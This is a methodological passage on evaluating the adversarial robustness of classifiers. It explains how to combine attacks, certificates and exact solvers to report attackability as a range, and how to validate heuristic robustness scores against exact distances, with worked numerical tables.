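The analyst should first fix the norm, the budget and what counts as an error, and draw the test inputs at random. The analyst can then calibrate the surrogate on cases that an exact solver can finish, such as smaller networks with the same architecture and training, or the full network at smaller budgets. If the surrogate is wrong on these cases, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones.

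On the full network, the cheapest order is usually to run a strong attack on every input, try to certify the ones that survive, and give an exact solver a fixed time for each of the rest. Every input then falls into one of three groups. Suppose 1,000 inputs give these results:

| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Attack found | 300 |
| Certified | 550 |
| Undecided | 150 |

At least 300 inputs are attackable, and at most 450 are if the 150 undecided inputs are included, so between 30% and 45% of this test set is attackable. The report should give both ends of the range, the undecided share of 15%, and the time limit.

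Leaving out the undecided inputs would give 300/850, or 35%. That figure is right only if about 53 of the 150 undecided inputs are attackable, and nothing in the results supports this. The attack failed on the undecided inputs and the certificate could not prove them robust, so they are not a random sample.

More computation can narrow the range. If a longer run settles 100 of the undecided inputs, finding attacks on 15 and proving that the other 85 have none within the budget, the range shrinks from between 30% and 45% to between 31.5% and 36.5%. The longer run does not reduce the sampling error from testing only 1,000 inputs. An estimate for the whole population would widen the original range by about three points at each end, at 95% confidence.

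We can rank two classifiers on the test set with certainty only if their ranges do not overlap. A second classifier with a range of 47% to 50% is more attackable than the first, but one with a range of 40% to 50% may or may not be.

For each input to a multi-label classifier, a verified attack gives a lower bound on the number of labels that can be flipped within the budget, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Averaging each bound over the inputs gives the two ends of the range. If the classifier is linear and has few labels, an exact count can replace both bounds.

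Scores without a guarantee, such as CLEVER or the Soft Attackability Estimator (SAE), need a separate test. The test should cover many models that differ in architecture and training method, because a single setting that changes both the score and the true answer can make them correlate perfectly, as in SAE's validation. The analyst should choose the score's own settings, such as the number of samples, using models outside the test.

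The test should also compare individual inputs, because averages can hide large errors. Here a score estimates the distances of two inputs for each of two classifiers:

| Classifier | Input | Exact distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both columns give an average distance of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so the score ranks the classifiers correctly. But for each classifier, it rates the wrong input as more vulnerable. Such a score could help someone choose between A and B, but not decide which inputs need protection.

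When exact distances are unavailable, attacks and certificates can expose some errors. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.03 and a certificate rules out any attack below 0.02, the exact distance is between 0.02 and 0.03, so an estimate of 0.05 is wrong. Estimates of 0.022 and 0.028 are both possible, and deciding between them requires a better attack, a tighter certificate or an exact solution.
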